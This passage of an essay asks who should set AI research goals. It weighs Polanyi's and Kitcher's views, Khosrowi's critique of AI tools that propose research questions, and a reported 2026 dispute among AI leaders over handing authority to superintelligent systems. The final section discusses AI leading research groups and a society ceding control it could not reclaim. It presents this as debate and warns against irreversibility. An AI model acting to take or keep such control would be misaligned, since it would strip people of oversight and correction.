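This discussion is a standard for judging whatever institutions a society has, and science can be well-ordered even if nobody holds the discussion. In 2009, Julian Reiss and Kitcher used the standard to criticise medical research for neglecting diseases that mostly affect poor countries.

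Kitcher doesn't want research to follow opinion polls, because people may not know what research can deliver. O'Donovan and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of AI researchers thought AI couldn't improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in an official survey. Some of those members of the public might change their minds after hearing what AlphaFold has done for biologists, and some researchers after hearing from people who have lost work to AI. The two groups already agree on the three main harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

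### A field with few independent choosers

Polanyi's argument depends on having many independent researchers who can see one another's results. Frontier AI research doesn't fit that description well. AAAI observes that the leading models are too large and expensive for universities to develop, and O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI research as rapidly becoming private. Companies also keep important results secret. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report, it may have made the race safer, but it also kept outsiders from adjusting their work to what Anthropic had learned.

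The number of funders matters because independent funders make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 10% chance of recognising the value of an unfashionable idea. With 100 independent funders, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. With five, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and lower still if all five hire similar people and watch the same benchmarks. But a hundred small funders couldn't each pay to train a frontier model. Polanyi's approach still suits the large amount of AI research that is cheap and open, but it does little to justify letting a handful of executives choose goals for everyone.

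The present arrangement does badly by Kitcher's standard. The executives answer mainly to investors and customers, and people who can't afford the products have little influence. But his standard doesn't settle who should enforce it. Somebody has to select the experts who inform the citizens, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

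A citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of people hear evidence and make recommendations, is a practical way to approximate the discussion Kitcher describes. Companies can ignore its advice unless a government backs it with money or law. The concentration of AI research in a few companies helps here, because a government can license five companies more easily than five thousand. The 1974 pause on gene splicing was likewise easier to follow because few laboratories were involved.

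Polanyi's and Kitcher's ideas suit different kinds of project. If a university team wastes a year on an odd idea, outsiders lose little, and requiring their permission would mostly discourage odd ideas. A programme to build superintelligence could harm everyone and might be impossible to undo, so the public has a much stronger claim to a say in it.

### Should AI help choose the questions?

Some developers want AI to take over part of the work of choosing research goals. Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, distinguishes systems that work towards a goal people have set, such as AlphaFold, from systems that help set the goal. SciMuse, which suggests research ideas, is one of the systems that help set goals. Max Planck group leaders gave nearly a quarter of its ideas at least four points out of five for interest, and its developers then trained other models to predict the ratings. Another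 approach is to map which concepts appear together in published papers and forecast which pairs scientists will connect next.

Khosrowi's main objection is that these forecasts can change what they are supposed to predict. In the same way, a forecast that a bank will run short of money may lead customers to withdraw their savings, which causes the shortage. Suppose a system predicts that scientists will connect 100 pairs of ideas within five years, and they would have connected 30 of them anyway. If the prediction persuades them to connect another 30, the system's accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, although the system itself has not improved. Developers can avoid this problem by testing the system on old papers, but such a test shows only that it can predict what scientists do without its influence.

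A system that influences scientists might:

- speed up discoveries they would have made anyway;
- lead them to valuable work they would have missed;
- lead them to work that isn't worth doing;
- draw them away from valuable work;
- save them from work that isn't worth doing.

Khosrowi says nobody has the evidence to tell which of these effects would dominate. A funder could measure part of the influence by publishing a random half of a system's recommendations and keeping the rest secret. If scientists took up 60% of the published ideas and 30% of the secret ones, half of the system's apparent success with the published ideas would come from its influence. The funder would still need a separate standard to judge whether the extra work was worth doing.

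Khosrowi says developers often overlook the need for that standard. They go from predicting that scientists will connect two ideas to recommending that they should, which is faulty in the same way as inferring "ought" from "can". Scientists may be likely to connect two ideas only because the subject is well funded or because researchers at powerful institutions study it.

Human funding committees also favor fashionable topics. Khosrowi replies that automation spreads the same faults much more widely. Bisht and colleagues got similar hypotheses from 12 different models, so scientists who consult several systems may still get much the same advice.

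Khosrowi doubts that the work would divide neatly under the natural compromise, in which people set the values and AI finds the best way to serve them. Researchers often discover what matters as they go along. Work on machine learning, for example, revealed problems of bias that then became research topics themselves. A system may also have absorbed values that its users can't detect, and scientists in a hurry to publish may accept its suggestions without much thought. These are good reasons for people to review the choice of question throughout the research, but weaker reasons to refuse AI's suggestions altogether, and Khosrowi doesn't go that far. He also concedes that it is unclear whether scientists will adopt such systems widely.

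### The argument over handing control to AI

In November 2026 a similar disagreement about much more powerful systems divided the leaders of AI companies. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give orders to their human members. But he has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

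Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

Those who favour handing some decisions to AI argue that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, and that the same reasoning applies to research. The comparison is reasonable where everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, as in driving, where passengers choose the destination and nobody wants a crash. But people disagree about research goals, such as whether to devote a year's computing power to malaria, Alzheimer's disease or a better AI model. An AI system might be far better than any scientist at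 reaching each of these goals and still have no special claim to choose among them.

The head of a laboratory picks the problem and runs the work, so an AI system that led a research group would do both. Under Heidari and Mohseni's requirement of human direction, people who can be held accountable would still have to choose the problem.

It also matters whether people can reverse a decision. A hospital that lets AI set drug doses can return the job to its doctors after a bad month, provided they still know how to do it. A society that gave AI control over the institutions able to overrule it might be unable to take that control back. Wang's and Altman's objection is most persuasive in the second case. But they and a few colleagues already decide what some of the world's most capable systems will be built to do, so keeping humans in control wouldn't by itself give the public a say.
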